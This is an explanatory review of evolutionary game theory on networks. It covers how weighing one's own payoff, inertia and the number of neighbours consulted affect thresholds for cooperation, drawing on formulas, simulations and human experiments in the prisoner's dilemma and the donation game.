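If players consult all their neighbours, Q is 1 − θ and the threshold is d(1 + θ)/(1 − θ). This threshold is three times the death-birth value when θ is 0.5 and nineteen times when θ is 0.9. Setting θ to 1/(d + 1) gives d + 2, the threshold for imitation that Ohtsuki and colleagues found in 2006. Cooperation is favoured when the personal weight θ is below (b − dc)/(b + dc). With six neighbours and b/c = 8, this limit is 1/7, which is also the value of θ under imitation, so in a very large population the imitation rule is exactly at the limit.

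The table shows the critical ratio when each player has six neighbours.

| Personal weight (θ) | Consult 2, N = 100 | Consult 3, N = 100 | Consult all 6, N = 100 | Consult all 6, very large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.68 | 6.68 | 6.68 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 9.42 | 8.72 | 8.31 | 7.33 |
| 0.25 | 15.3 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 37.8 | 28.4 | 23.4 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 1,064 | 233 | 134 | 54 |
| 0.9 | none | none | none | 114 |

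Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, derived the same threshold for players who consult all their neighbours. They emphasised that in a finite population, cooperation cannot be favoured once θ passes a tipping point of 1 − 2d/N. With 100 players (N) and six neighbours each (d), the tipping point is 0.88. As θ approaches it, the critical ratio grows without limit, and just past it the ratio is very large and negative.

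The simulations used square grids where everyone has four neighbours. Each run started with about half the players cooperating, and the test was whether the average final share of cooperators was above one half. On a grid of 36 players, the theoretical thresholds for b/c are 4.85, 14.2 and 34.8 for personal weights (θ) of 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and the simulations crossed the one-half mark close to those values. At θ = 0.8, which is above this grid's tipping point of 7/9, raising the benefit made cooperators less common, as the theory predicts. On a grid of 400 players the tipping point is 0.98, and cooperation could still succeed at θ = 0.8 if b/c exceeded about 40. A personal weight therefore harms cooperation more in small populations, but it still does some harm in large ones.

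### What exactly does the harm

Wang and Szolnoki were surprised that a personal weight hinders cooperation, since it applies equally to cooperators and defectors and makes both less likely to switch. It hinders cooperation because it has two effects, and only one matters for the outcome.

If payoffs had no influence, a player with a personal weight of θ would keep its strategy with probability θ and otherwise copy a random neighbour. This would slow the process, as a fixed chance of not revising does, without changing which strategy is more likely to win. When payoffs do matter, the personal weight also brings a revising player's own payoff into the comparison with its neighbours, which favours defectors because they do well next to cooperators. Suppose Ada cooperates and her neighbour Eva defects. Eva is doing well partly because Ada helps her, which makes Eva more likely to keep defecting,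 while Ada is doing badly partly because she helps Eva, which makes her more likely to switch. Both are therefore more likely to end up as defectors than if they had ignored their own payoffs.

In this model, altruism suffers because players hold on to strategies that have earned them high payoffs, not because they are slow to change. If players skipped 90% of their turns regardless of payoff and used the death-birth rule on the rest, the critical ratio would remain at 6.68. If they consulted all their neighbours with a personal weight of 0.9, no benefit would be large enough to favour altruism.

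Weight on oneself does not always harm cooperation. Ohtsuki and colleagues had represented imitation as a link from each player to itself on the network used for copying. Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki also added such a link to the network used for the game, so that each player is partly its own partner. They argue that this makes sense in biology, where an organism's offspring often live next to it. A cooperator with this link receives some of its own help, which lowers the threshold for cooperation.

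On a very large square grid with four neighbours, the threshold is 4 when neither weight is present. If both weights are 0.1, it falls to 3.52, so self-interaction helps altruism more than an equally strong personal weight in copying (θ) harms it. If θ is three times the weight in the game, the threshold rises to 4.52 (at 0.3 and 0.1) and then returns to 4 (at 0.6 and 0.2). The study also derived the large-population result in two unrelated ways, by random walks and by pair approximation, so the harmful effect of θ is unlikely to come from the method of calculation.

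### How many neighbours to consult

When θ is 0, the number of neighbours a player consults, s, does not affect the threshold as long as it is at least two. The first-order part of the condition disappears, leaving Q(u0 − u2) > 0. Since Q is positive, only the sign of u0 − u2 matters, and that sign does not depend on s. In simulations by Wang, Zhou and colleagues with 100 players and six neighbours each, cooperation also became favoured at the same b/c for every s above 1.

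But the strength of selection does depend on s, the number of neighbours a player consults. With six neighbours each, Q is 0.6 when players consult two of them and 1 when they consult all six. At b/c = 8, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is about 1.06% in the first case and 1.10% in the second. This illustrates a warning in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* that the critical ratio alone is not enough to compare how well different populations support cooperation.

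When θ is positive, consulting more neighbours lowers the threshold. Each additional neighbour brings another second-order rival into the lottery, which increases the weight of the contest that cooperators can win. The returns diminish, because Q is proportional to 1 − 1/s, which is 0 for one neighbour, 1/2 for two, 2/3 for three and 5/6 for six. If the player's own success counts as much as each neighbour's, the critical ratio in a large population is

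d + 2(d − 1)/(s − 1).

For 100 players with six neighbours each, the exact values are 20.2 when players consult two neighbours, 13.0 for three, 10.8 for four, 9.8 for five and 9.1 for all six. Most of the improvement comes from the first few neighbours.

Having more neighbours (a higher d) raises the threshold even under death-birth, but for a given d, consulting more of them (a higher s) lowers the threshold or leaves it unchanged. In dense networks, players may have to consult several neighbours before cooperation can be favoured at all. If one's own success counts as much as each neighbour's, s must exceed (N − 2)/(N − 2d), where N is the number of players. In a network of 100 players, consulting two neighbours is enough if each player has six, but players with 40 neighbours each must consult at least five.

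Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, describe this pattern in another way. They study games in groups of any size, and measure how varied a player's information is by the probability that two randomly chosen pieces of it come from different groups. On an ordinary network each link is a group of two, so any two neighbours count as different sources. If players ignore their own payoffs, the measure is 1 for every s above 1, and the threshold is the same for all of them. If players include their own payoffs, a player and a neighbour count as the same source, because both belong to the same group. The measure then falls to (s − 1)/(s + 1), which is 1/3 when players consult two neighbours and 5/7 when they consult six.

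These fractions are also the share of possible pairings in the lottery that set two neighbours against each other, rather than a neighbour against the player who is revising. For groups of two, Lin and colleagues' condition gives d + 2(d − 1)/(s − 1), the same as Wang, Zhou and colleagues found. Lin and colleagues also conclude that counting one's own payoff harms cooperation.

### Why pairwise comparison fails

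A player who consults only one neighbour never compares two neighbours with each other. Q is 0, the second-order contest disappears, and the condition for cooperation becomes

2θ[−b − c(N − 1)] > 0.

A cooperator always loses the first-order contest, so selection never favours cooperation under pairwise comparison. If Eva, a defector, compares herself with Ada, a cooperator, everything Ada has given her makes her more likely to remain a defector. Ada could outperform Eva's other neighbours, but the comparison does not include them. Changing θ does not help. When s is 1, a personal weight of 0.01 rules out cooperation just as 0.5 does, although selection against cooperation is weaker at 0.01.

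The critical ratio in this case is 1 − N, or −99 in a population of 100. Because the ratio is negative, selection can favour only spite, which *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* describes as even worse than defection. In a population of 100, selection favours spite only if the harm to each neighbour is more than 99 times the spiteful player's own loss. Spite can succeed because the victims are the player's direct rivals, but the required harm grows with the population, so in a large population spite is almost as unlikely to succeed as altruism.

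The critical ratio is also close to 1 − N when θ is close to 1, no matter how many neighbours players consult. Players then rely almost entirely on their own success, and second-order competition is too weak to matter. Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out that 1 − N is also the critical ratio in a well-mixed population. The network still determines who plays whom, but it no longer gives cooperators any advantage. Researchers had seen something similar in models where players look only at their own payoff and switch strategy if it falls below the level they aspire to.

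Pairwise comparison, like birth-death updating, fails to favour altruism because it involves only first-order competition. The imitation rule mixes first-order and second-order competition, so altruism can still spread, but the threshold is higher than under death-birth updating.

### Unequal information and irregular networks

The formulas assume that all players consult the same number of neighbours. Wang, Zhou and colleagues relaxed this assumption in simulations of 100 players with five neighbours each. They used three populations, in each of which players consulted three neighbours on average. In the first, everybody consulted three. In the second, 20 players consulted one neighbour, 20 consulted two, and so on up to five. In the third, 48 players consulted three neighbours, 20 each consulted two and four, and 6 each consulted one and five.

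When players ignored their own success, the critical ratio was the same whether everybody consulted three neighbours, the number consulted clustered around three, or it was spread evenly. When players took their own success into account, the ratio was lowest where everybody consulted three, so variation made cooperation harder. This is again because each additional neighbour consulted helps cooperation less than the one before. If a player's own success counts as much as each neighbour's, the critical ratio on this network is 15.6 when everybody consults two neighbours, 10.3 with three and 8.6 with four. A player who consults one neighbour fewer than average therefore harms cooperation more than a player who consults one more helps it. The weight of second-order competition depends on the average of 1 − 1/s, where s is the number of neighbours a player consults. This average is 0.67 if everybody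 consults three neighbours, 0.62 in the population clustered around three and 0.54 in the evenly spread one.

The simulations also covered two kinds of irregular network with an average of six neighbours and a minimum of three. Small-world networks consist mostly of local links with a few random long-distance ones. Barabási–Albert networks grow by adding players who prefer to link to those who already have many links, which produces a few very well-connected players. When players ignored their own success, the critical ratio was about 6.4 on the small-world networks and 7.2 on the Barabási–Albert networks, compared with 6.68 on a regular network. On both, it was the same for every s above 1. When players counted their own success as much as each neighbour's, the critical ratio fell as s rose, just as on regular networks. The network's structure therefore changed the critical ratio somewhat,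 but not the effects of θ and s.

On irregular networks, the effect of variation in s also depends on which players are well informed. *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* searched for the best way to distribute a fixed total amount of information about neighbours. Equal shares were best on a regular network, but on a network with very unequal degrees, cooperation did best when players with more neighbours also consulted more of them. The worst distribution on that network could make selection favour spite.

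### What the result assumes

The mathematical case for ignoring one's own success is solid, since several derivations and the simulations give the same result. Wang and Szolnoki showed that weighing one's own success also hinders cooperation in other two-player prisoner's dilemmas, and when players are more likely to copy some neighbours than others. But the conclusion depends on several assumptions, and changing some of them can reverse it.

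The finding that weighing one's own success hinders cooperation assumes that players interact in pairs and that everyone has the same personal weight, θ. In group projects, Wang, Zhou and colleagues themselves found networks on which more personal weight helps cooperation. Unequal personal weights can also reverse the result. The critical ratio indicates which strategy selection favours, not how much people earn, so Wang, Zhou and colleagues' remark that resistance to change does not necessarily serve a community's well-being needs a separate argument.

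The network is also fixed, so players cannot drop a neighbour who defects or move to a more cooperative neighbourhood. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (2023) examines populations that alternate between two networks, each made up of a sparse community and a dense one. On either network alone, selection favours cooperation only in populations of fewer than 17 players, and favours spite in larger ones. If the population switches between the networks, selection can favour cooperation at any population size, provided that b/c is greater than 7. A negative critical ratio on a fixed network therefore does not show that altruism would fail among people whose relationships change.

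All the formulas hold for weak selection. Wang and Szolnoki acknowledge that their result contradicts many simulations with stronger selection, in which reluctance to change strategy considerably helped cooperators.

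## The case for holding on: inertia when payoffs matter strongly

Most of the simulations that favour inertia use far stronger selection than the formulas so far assume. In a typical setting, from Hauert and Szabó's *Game theory and physics* (2005), two cooperators earn 1 each per game, and players revise their strategies by pairwise comparison with noise K = 0.1. When a player compares payoffs with a neighbour who earns 1 more, the player copies that neighbour 99.995% of the time. If the neighbour earns 1 less, the player copies about once in 22,000 comparisons. Under weak selection, both chances would be close to 50%. Wang and Szolnoki found that inertia also hinders cooperation in group games under weak selection. They set the cost of cooperating at 0.01 or less, whereas earlier simulations had set it at 1.

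### Blocks of cooperators on a ring

In influential simulations of this kind in 1992, Nowak and May placed players on a square grid, where each adopted the strategy of whoever had earned most among its neighbours and itself. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) call this rule unconditional imitation in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*. The rule is deterministic, so even a tiny difference in payoff decides who is copied. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted, even though each player included its own payoff in the comparison.

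The reason is easy to see on a ring, or cycle. Suppose Ada is at the edge of a block of at least three cooperators, and her neighbour Eva is the first in a long row of defectors. The benefit b is 3 and the cost c is 1.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the block | 2 | b − c | 2 |
| Ada, at the edge of the block | 1 | b/2 − c | 0.5 |
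| Eva, the first defector | 1 | b/2 | 1.5 |
| Defector beyond Eva | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose players copy their most successful neighbour and ignore their own payoff. Eva's neighbours are Ada, who earns 0.5, and a defector who earns 0, so Eva copies Ada and becomes a cooperator. Ada's neighbours are a cooperator who earns 2 and Eva, who earns 1.5, so Ada stays a cooperator. Both comparisons favour cooperation whenever b is greater than 2c, and the block of cooperators then grows at both ends. Ohtsuki and colleagues found the same threshold for death-birth updating on a large cycle under weak selection.

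If players count their own payoff, Eva compares her 1.5 with Ada's 0.5 and goes on defecting. She would do so even if the benefit were larger, because she receives as much help as Ada and gives none. Ada still sees the cooperator behind her with a high payoff and goes on cooperating. The border does not move, so altruism neither spreads nor disappears.

Eva's success stops altruism from spreading, but Ada's own payoff doesn't protect it, because she earns less than Eva however large the benefit b is. Ada keeps cooperating only because her other neighbour does well. If b is below 2c, that neighbour earns less than Eva, and the block shrinks whether or not players count their own payoff.

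A switching cost protects Ada more directly. Eva earns c more than Ada, so if b is below 2c and changing strategy costs Ada more than c, Ada has no reason to copy Eva. Any block of two or more cooperators then survives, however small b is. Here inertia preserves altruism that copying would have eliminated, but it also prevents Eva from ever joining the block.

### Straight borders on a grid

On a grid, a cooperator at a straight border has more cooperating neighbours than the defector it faces, so blocks of cooperators can advance even when players count their own payoff. With four neighbours each, the cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and the defector has one; with eight, they have five and three. The table shows what happens to the border under unconditional imitation in the donation game.

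| Network | Block shrinks if b/c is | Border stands still if b/c is | Block grows if b/c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, own payoff ignored | below 2 | – | above 2 |
| Ring, own payoff counted | below 2 | above 2 | never |
| Grid, four neighbours | below 1.33 | 1.33 to 2 | above 2 |
| Grid, eight neighbours | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 4 | above 4 |

The two rows for grids hold whether or not players count their own payoff. A defector at a straight border has other border defectors beside it who earn just as much, so the best payoff it sees is the same either way. The frozen range on a grid therefore comes from the layout, whereas the border on a ring freezes because players compare their neighbours' payoffs with their own.

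Players in such models often stop changing strategy. *On the geometric structures in evolutionary games on square and triangular lattices* (2018) tracked how often players on a square grid changed strategy over 10,000 rounds. For most payoffs, only a small fraction of players changed at all, and these switched back and forth almost every round. All players kept switching, about every four rounds, only when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was between 1.8 and 2.

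### A ring on which cooperators become the majority

Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked (1996), in *Altruists, Egoists and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model*, studied a rule under which blocks of cooperators on a ring can grow even though players count their own payoff. Each player compares the average payoff of the cooperators it sees with that of the defectors it sees, counting itself in its own group. Eva now averages her own payoff with that of the defector beyond her, who earns nothing, so the defectors' average is b/4. Ada earns b/2 − c, so Eva switches to cooperation if b is greater than 4c.

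Above that threshold, the process ends either with no cooperators or with at least 60% of players cooperating. Long rows of defectors shrink from both ends until only two or three are left, while blocks of three or more cooperators survive. The pattern with the fewest surviving cooperators is therefore three cooperators followed by two defectors, repeated around the ring. If the starting strategies are random, the probability that at least one block of cooperators survives approaches 1 as the ring gets longer.

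Eshel and colleagues then let players occasionally change strategy by accident. A lone defector among cooperators spreads to at most three players. A lone cooperator among defectors disappears, but three neighbouring cooperators can convert most of the ring. Cooperation then disappears only if accidents destroy every block of cooperators at once, and the number of accidents needed grows with the population. If accidents are rare, a large population therefore spends nearly all its time with at least 60% cooperators. If b is below 4c, however, only universal defection survives the accidents.

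This model supports the claim that altruism can survive among people who count their own success, but it suggests that inertia contributes little. When Eshel and colleagues gave players a fixed chance of not revising their strategy in a given round, border players stopped flipping back and forth, but the 60% result stayed the same.

### Simulations in which inertia raises cooperation

Other researchers have added inertia to noisy rules and measured the steady share of cooperators. In *Effects of diverse inertia on scale-free–networked prisoner's dilemma games* (2010), players on a scale-free network update their strategies by a modified pairwise comparison rule that gives each player its own degree of inertia. Inertia raised the share of cooperators significantly, and an intermediate amount of variation between players raised it most. The paper attributes the gain to feedback between payoffs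 and strategies and to the shape of the pairwise comparison formula, and finds that players with a moderate number of neighbours matter most.

*Effects of inertia on evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game* (2012) reports that cooperation on a square grid was highest at intermediate levels of inertia. Defectors soon invaded when inertia was small, and when it was large the share of cooperators stayed at its starting level because hardly anyone switched. This is one of two studies that Wang and Szolnoki cite as evidence that appropriate inertia promotes cooperation.

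In *Behavior inertia of individuals promotes cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2020), a player becomes less willing to change its strategy the longer it has kept it. This inertia raised cooperation compared with the traditional model, and lowering the parameter that links inertia to persistence raised it further.

Two related rules make players less ready to switch strategies. In *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2012), only dissatisfied players could change strategy, and cooperation increased regardless of the starting arrangement. In *Repeated thinking promotes cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2012), a player considers a neighbour's strategy several times and switches only if every consideration favours it. Cooperation increased with the number of considerations required.

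The pairwise comparison formula suggests one reason such caution can help. Take two neighbours whose payoffs differ by exactly K, the amount of noise. With no switching cost, the poorer one copies the richer one with probability 73%, and the richer one copies the poorer one with probability 27%, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. A switching cost of 3K reduces these probabilities to 11.9% and 1.8%, a ratio of 6.6 to 1. As the cost increases, the ratio approaches 7.4 to 1, the square of the original ratio.

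Inertia of this kind blocks mistaken switches more than sensible ones, and for rare switches it has the same effect as doubling the strength of selection. Considering each switch three times would have an even larger effect. If each consideration followed pairwise comparison, a sensible switch would have a 39% chance of going ahead and a mistaken one 1.9%, a ratio of 20 to 1.

However, more accurate copying does not always help cooperators. Wu, Rong and Holme (2009), in *Diversity of reproduction time scale promotes cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma games*, note that on some networks cooperation is highest at a moderate level of noise. If inertia works partly by reducing the effect of noise, it should help cooperators when noise is above that level and harm them when it is below.

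### Inertia itself or differences in inertia

Wu and colleagues tested uniform and mixed reluctance in the same model. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid, each with four neighbours, and made selection very strong (K = 0.01). Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector facing a cooperator earned slightly more than 1, and all other payoffs were 0. At each opportunity, a player revised its strategy with probability p, so a low p means high inertia. A player's fitness was a weighted average of its past and present payoffs, which was reset after each revision.

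When everyone had the same p, cooperation was highest at an intermediate value. It peaked when players revised at about 12% of their opportunities if past payoffs had a weight of 0.9, and at about 41% if the weight was 0.1. Wu and colleagues explain that frequent revision exposes cooperators to exploitation by defectors, who earn more on average, while rare revision gives defectors at the edges of blocks time to build up high fitness. Because payoffs accumulate between revisions, revising less often affects the level of cooperation as well as slowing the process.

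Uniform inertia can help, but a mixture of slow and fast revisers helped more. When half the players revised at 10% of their opportunities and half at 90%, more of them cooperated than when everybody revised at 50%, which gives the same average rate, or at 18%, which gives the same average time between revisions. When the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was 1.1, about 71% of the mixed population cooperated, including 76% of the slow players and 66% of the fast ones. The slow players had higher fitness on average, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the fast ones acted as their followers.

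Differences between players can produce this kind of gain even when nobody is reluctant to change. Szolnoki, Perc and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of aging on the evolution of cooperation*, varied how likely players on a square grid were to pass on their strategies. Older players had more influence, and cooperation increased as influence became more unequal. With the most unequal distribution, cooperators could take over completely, which never happened in a prisoner's dilemma with equal influence.

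Unequal influence was only part of the explanation. Cooperation rose further when players who had just copied a strategy lost their influence and had to rebuild it, although this made influence only slightly more unequal. An influential cooperator was then surrounded by players who had copied it and could not yet pass on any strategy. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that the details of who copies whom matter as well as the differences between players. The mixed population studied by Wu and colleagues may therefore owe its advantage to having leaders and followers, which reluctance is only one way to create.

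### Revising together or one at a time

Herings, Peeters and Tenev, in *Directed reciprocity subverts cooperation in highly adaptive populations*, studied uniform inertia without accumulation of past payoffs. They extended the model of Eshel and colleagues to a ring of 60 players with a third strategy, partial cooperation, which helps only one of the two neighbours. In every round, each player kept its strategy with a fixed probability, from 0 to 95%, and otherwise adopted whichever strategy had the highest average payoff among itself and its neighbours. Over 12.3 million runs, higher inertia led players to carry out a larger share of the possible helpful acts, except when partial cooperators never favoured the neighbour who had just helped them. The gain was small when they seldom favoured that neighbour and large when they usually did.

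Herings and colleagues explain that defectors quickly eliminate isolated cooperators at first, and that inertia gives cooperators more time to form blocks. Later, when these blocks grow at the defectors' expense, inertia makes the blocks less likely to suffer losses at their edges.

All players in this model revise at the same time unless inertia holds some back, so inertia may help partly by breaking up simultaneous changes. For example, under the rule of Eshel and colleagues with b greater than 4c, two neighbouring cooperators surrounded by defectors would both switch to defection, and the two defectors next to them would switch to cooperation. If all four switch at once, they leave two isolated cooperators, who disappear in the next round.

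If only one player revises at a time, each of the four is equally likely to go first. Half the time a defector goes first, and its switch produces a block of three cooperators that then grows. This raises the pair's chance of survival from zero to one half. Very high inertia has the same effect because it makes simultaneous switches rare. But if players already revise one at a time, giving everyone the same inertia would only slow the process.

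### Other rules and other games

The strong-selection results vary considerably with the update rule. Under pairwise comparison without inertia, Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators on a square grid survive only if c/(b − c) is below 0.0211, so the benefit must be more than 48 times the cost. Under unconditional imitation, on a grid with the same number of neighbours, cooperators advance along a straight border with defectors when b is greater than 2c. Hauert and Szabó also found that cooperators do significantly better on random regular networks than on a grid, even when players have the same number of neighbours on both.

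Random copying can even help cooperators by disturbing a static border between them and defectors. Roca and colleagues simulated a grid where each player has eight neighbours. Players used unconditional imitation most of the time and otherwise a noisier rule, under which a player looks at one random neighbour and may copy it if it earns more. In one prisoner's dilemma, each rule alone led to universal defection, but a wide range of mixtures led to almost universal cooperation. The noisier rule occasionally made a straight border uneven, and defectors next to the uneven parts then saw cooperators earning more than they did and switched in quick succession.

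This did not depend on one particular noisy rule, and Roca and colleagues also found it on scale-free networks. It is a counterexample to the idea that holding still protects altruism, because here the frozen border prevented cooperators from spreading. The extra cooperation appears in games where a player gains little by exploiting a cooperator and loses a lot by being exploited. In the donation game, however, their conditions for straight and uneven borders to advance both reduce to b > 4c, so a small amount of the noisy rule should not lower the threshold.

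Inertia can also hinder cooperation under strong selection. *Effects of inertia on the evolution of cooperation* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2018) examines a voluntary prisoner's dilemma on a square grid, where players can also opt out. Defectors displace cooperators, players who opt out displace defectors, and cooperators displace players who opt out. This cycle sustains cooperation, but inertia slowed it so much that eventually everyone opted out. Herings and colleagues list this study among those with a positive effect of inertia, but Jia and colleagues state that inertia impedes cooperation.

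### Steady shares and fixation probabilities

The simulations under strong selection mostly measure the share of cooperators after the population has settled. Hauert and Szabó, for example, averaged this share over 10,000 to a million rounds in populations of 160,000 to a million players. In populations that large, one strategy eventually dies out by chance, but this can take far longer than any simulation, so the share of cooperators usefully describes the population in the meantime.

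The weak-selection formulas are based on fixation probabilities, which can lead to a completely different conclusion. On a ring with unconditional imitation, where b is greater than 2c and players include their own payoff in the comparison, a lone cooperator always dies out. A lone defector spreads only until there are two or three defectors, so both fixation probabilities are zero. Yet a population that starts with a random mixture of strategies can keep many cooperators indefinitely, provided it contains at least three adjacent cooperators.

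The starting mixture also affects how large a gain appears. If half the players cooperate at the start and cooperation would otherwise collapse, inertia strong enough to prevent any switching keeps the share at 50%. This is a large gain over the 0% expected without inertia, but no gain by the one-half test that Wang and Szolnoki used. A rise from 0% to 40% would also count as promoting cooperation by the first measure but fail the one-half test.

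### How selection intensity changes the answer

On the ring, the effect of selection intensity can be worked out exactly for the rule with a personal weight θ, when players consult both neighbours. Whether a block grows or shrinks depends on who is more likely to switch when they revise, Eva or Ada. With c = 1, the border moves in the cooperators' favour on average if

b > 2 + (2/δ) × arsinh[m × sinh(δ)], where m = 2θ/(1 − θ).

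Here m is the weight of a player's own fitness relative to that of one neighbour, sinh is the hyperbolic sine and arsinh is its inverse. The table shows the resulting threshold for b/c.

| Personal weight (θ) | δ = 0.01 | δ = 1 | δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (own success ignored) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/3 (same weight as each neighbour) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 5.18 | 4.14 |
| 0.8 | 17.98 | 7.87 | 4.42 |

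Strong selection removes most of the harm that a large personal weight does under weak selection, because payoff differences then affect fitness so much that multiplying one player's fitness by eight hardly matters. But on a ring, the threshold is lowest at every selection intensity when players ignore their own success, so strong selection alone does not make a personal weight an advantage for cooperators.

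Strong selection also makes the border move very slowly if players count their own payoff. With θ = 1/3, δ = 10 and b = 3, Ada switches to defection about once in 150 revisions, and Eva switches to cooperation about once in 22,000. A block of 100 cooperators would lose about 13 members in 1,000 rounds and look almost stable, but it would disappear after roughly 7,500 rounds. With b = 8 the block would grow, but each end would advance only about once in 22,000 rounds, whereas it would advance almost every round if players ignored their own payoff.

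Unconditional imitation, which has no noise, is the extreme case of this slowness, and the border between cooperators and defectors freezes. With even a little noise the border moves again, in the cooperators' favour if b is greater than 4c and against them if b is smaller. On the ring, counting one's own success can therefore preserve altruism for a long time, but not permanently, when the benefit is between two and four times the cost.

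## Do people copy better-performing neighbours?

Supporters of copying and supporters of inertia disagree about how much a player's own success should count, but most of their models have players compare payoffs before changing strategy. Sceptics doubt that people do this, citing laboratory experiments in which people played these games for real money. In most of these experiments, cooperation declined on fixed networks much as it did among partners who changed every round.

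### Students on a small grid

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues set out to measure the rule people use to update their strategies. They divided 400 first-semester biology students in Germany into 25 groups of 16. Each group occupied a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges were joined, so that everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, the students simultaneously chose whether to cooperate or defect, making one choice for all four games, and then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned.

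In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, people played a donation game with b = €0.30 and c = €0.10, plus a fixed payment of €0.10 per game. Two cooperators therefore earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each, while a defector who met a cooperator earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, and players in ten groups had their positions reshuffled every round. If clusters protect cooperators, the groups with fixed neighbours should have cooperated more. However, stable clusters of cooperators never formed. Cooperation began at about 70% in both kinds of group and then fell, with no significant difference between them over the course of the game.

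The researchers first tried to explain the students' choices with unconditional imitation, which they call "imitate the best". At the start, 38% of choices did not fit this rule. That share shrank by about 4% of its value each round, to about 15% in the last one. A random choice would fit the rule half the time, so if the mismatches came from random choices, about three quarters of the early choices were random.

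Students also switched strategy when all their neighbours were doing the same as them. Defectors with four defecting neighbours switched to cooperation 25% of the time, and cooperators with four cooperating neighbours switched to defection 28% of the time, though the latter situation arose only 45 times. Switching this often quickly breaks up clusters of cooperators. If each of five neighbouring cooperators has a 28% chance of defecting in the next round, the chance that all five keep cooperating is only 19%. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who made this many random choices and otherwise copied their best-performing neighbour, cooperation declined as it had in the laboratory, and keeping the neighbours fixed made almost no difference.

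The better a neighbour with the other strategy had done, the more likely a student was to switch to it. The curves that Traulsen and colleagues fitted to the choices imply that when the best-performing neighbour with the other strategy earned as much as the student, a cooperator would switch 53% of the time and a defector only 31%. The fitted formula contains a constant that acts like a switching cost in pairwise comparison. It is clearly above zero for defectors and indistinguishable from zero for cooperators. Cooperators mostly met defectors who earned more, and defectors mostly met cooperators who earned less, so the two curves describe different ranges of payoffs and the comparison between them is imperfect.

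### More than a thousand pupils on two networks

Sixteen people may be too few for clusters to form. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reported a larger experiment, with 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. Of these, 625 played on a square grid with four neighbours each, and the other 604 played on a network with very unequal numbers of neighbours, from 2 to 16. Simulations had suggested that such unequal networks should be especially good for cooperation.

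Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone who faced a defector earned nothing. The pupils played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and 59 with neighbours who changed every round. In each round, they saw what their neighbours had done and earned in the previous one. With fixed neighbours, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to about 40% and then slowly to about 30%, and the decline was nearly identical on the two networks. When neighbours changed every round, cooperation was low from the start. The same pupils played both versions, so their experience of the game may partly explain this.

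Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues then looked for what predicted a pupil's next choice. The largest payoff difference between cooperators and defectors in the neighbourhood did not predict it. Pupils who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Pupils who had just defected responded little, and if anything were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had. To check that this pattern was not due to chance, the researchers randomly reassigned the pupils' series of choices to other positions a million times, and the link with neighbours' behaviour disappeared.

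### Responding to what neighbours do

Conditional cooperators are people who cooperate more when others cooperate. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call the version they found "moody" because the response also depends on what the person did last. Some pupils nearly always cooperated and others nearly always defected, whatever their neighbours did, but most fell between these extremes.

Conditional cooperation removes the second-order competition on which the case for copying depends. Eva, the defector with two cooperating neighbours, has a 55% chance of becoming a cooperator under death-birth. Ada is one of those two neighbours. If Ada's other neighbours all defected instead of cooperating, Ada would earn −1 and Eva's chance would fall to 48%. Eva is therefore influenced by the help Ada receives from people Eva never meets, which is how cooperation can spread from a cluster to the players at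 its edge. A conditional cooperator in Eva's place would count two cooperators out of four in both cases, so Ada's payoff would have no effect.

If each cooperating neighbour raises a player's chance of cooperating by the same amount, then on a regular network the average chance of cooperating in the next round depends only on the number of cooperators, not on their arrangement. Each cooperator has d neighbours, where d is the network's degree, so it raises the chances of d players wherever it is placed. Clustering the cooperators raises the chances of players inside the cluster and lowers those of players outside it by the same total amount.

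With moody conditional cooperation, clustering could make some difference, because cooperators respond to their neighbours and defectors hardly do. But *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), which some of the same researchers published before the large experiment in Aragón, predicted its result. In the paper's model, players behaved as people had in earlier experiments, and the level of cooperation was the same in a well-mixed population and on very different networks.

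*Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos, 2025) treats the influence of neighbours as a small correction to what people would do anyway, and calculates its size from responses recorded in earlier experiments. Without that influence, the average person would cooperate 28.4% of the time. If people respond to the fraction of their neighbours who cooperate, neighbours add about 7 percentage points on any network, bringing cooperation to about 35%. If people respond to the number of cooperating neighbours, each additional link adds about 0.6 of a percentage point, and cooperation would be 33% with four neighbours and 36% with ten. More neighbours would then help cooperation slightly, whereas under death-birth updating they raise the threshold for it to spread.

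On either calculation, about four fifths or more of the cooperation in these experiments does not depend on what neighbours do. Mittal and colleagues also found that the models' results depend on how often players change strategy for reasons unrelated to their neighbours. When such changes are rare, networks with unequal degrees can favour cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma even under pairwise comparison, but when they are frequent, selection favours defection.

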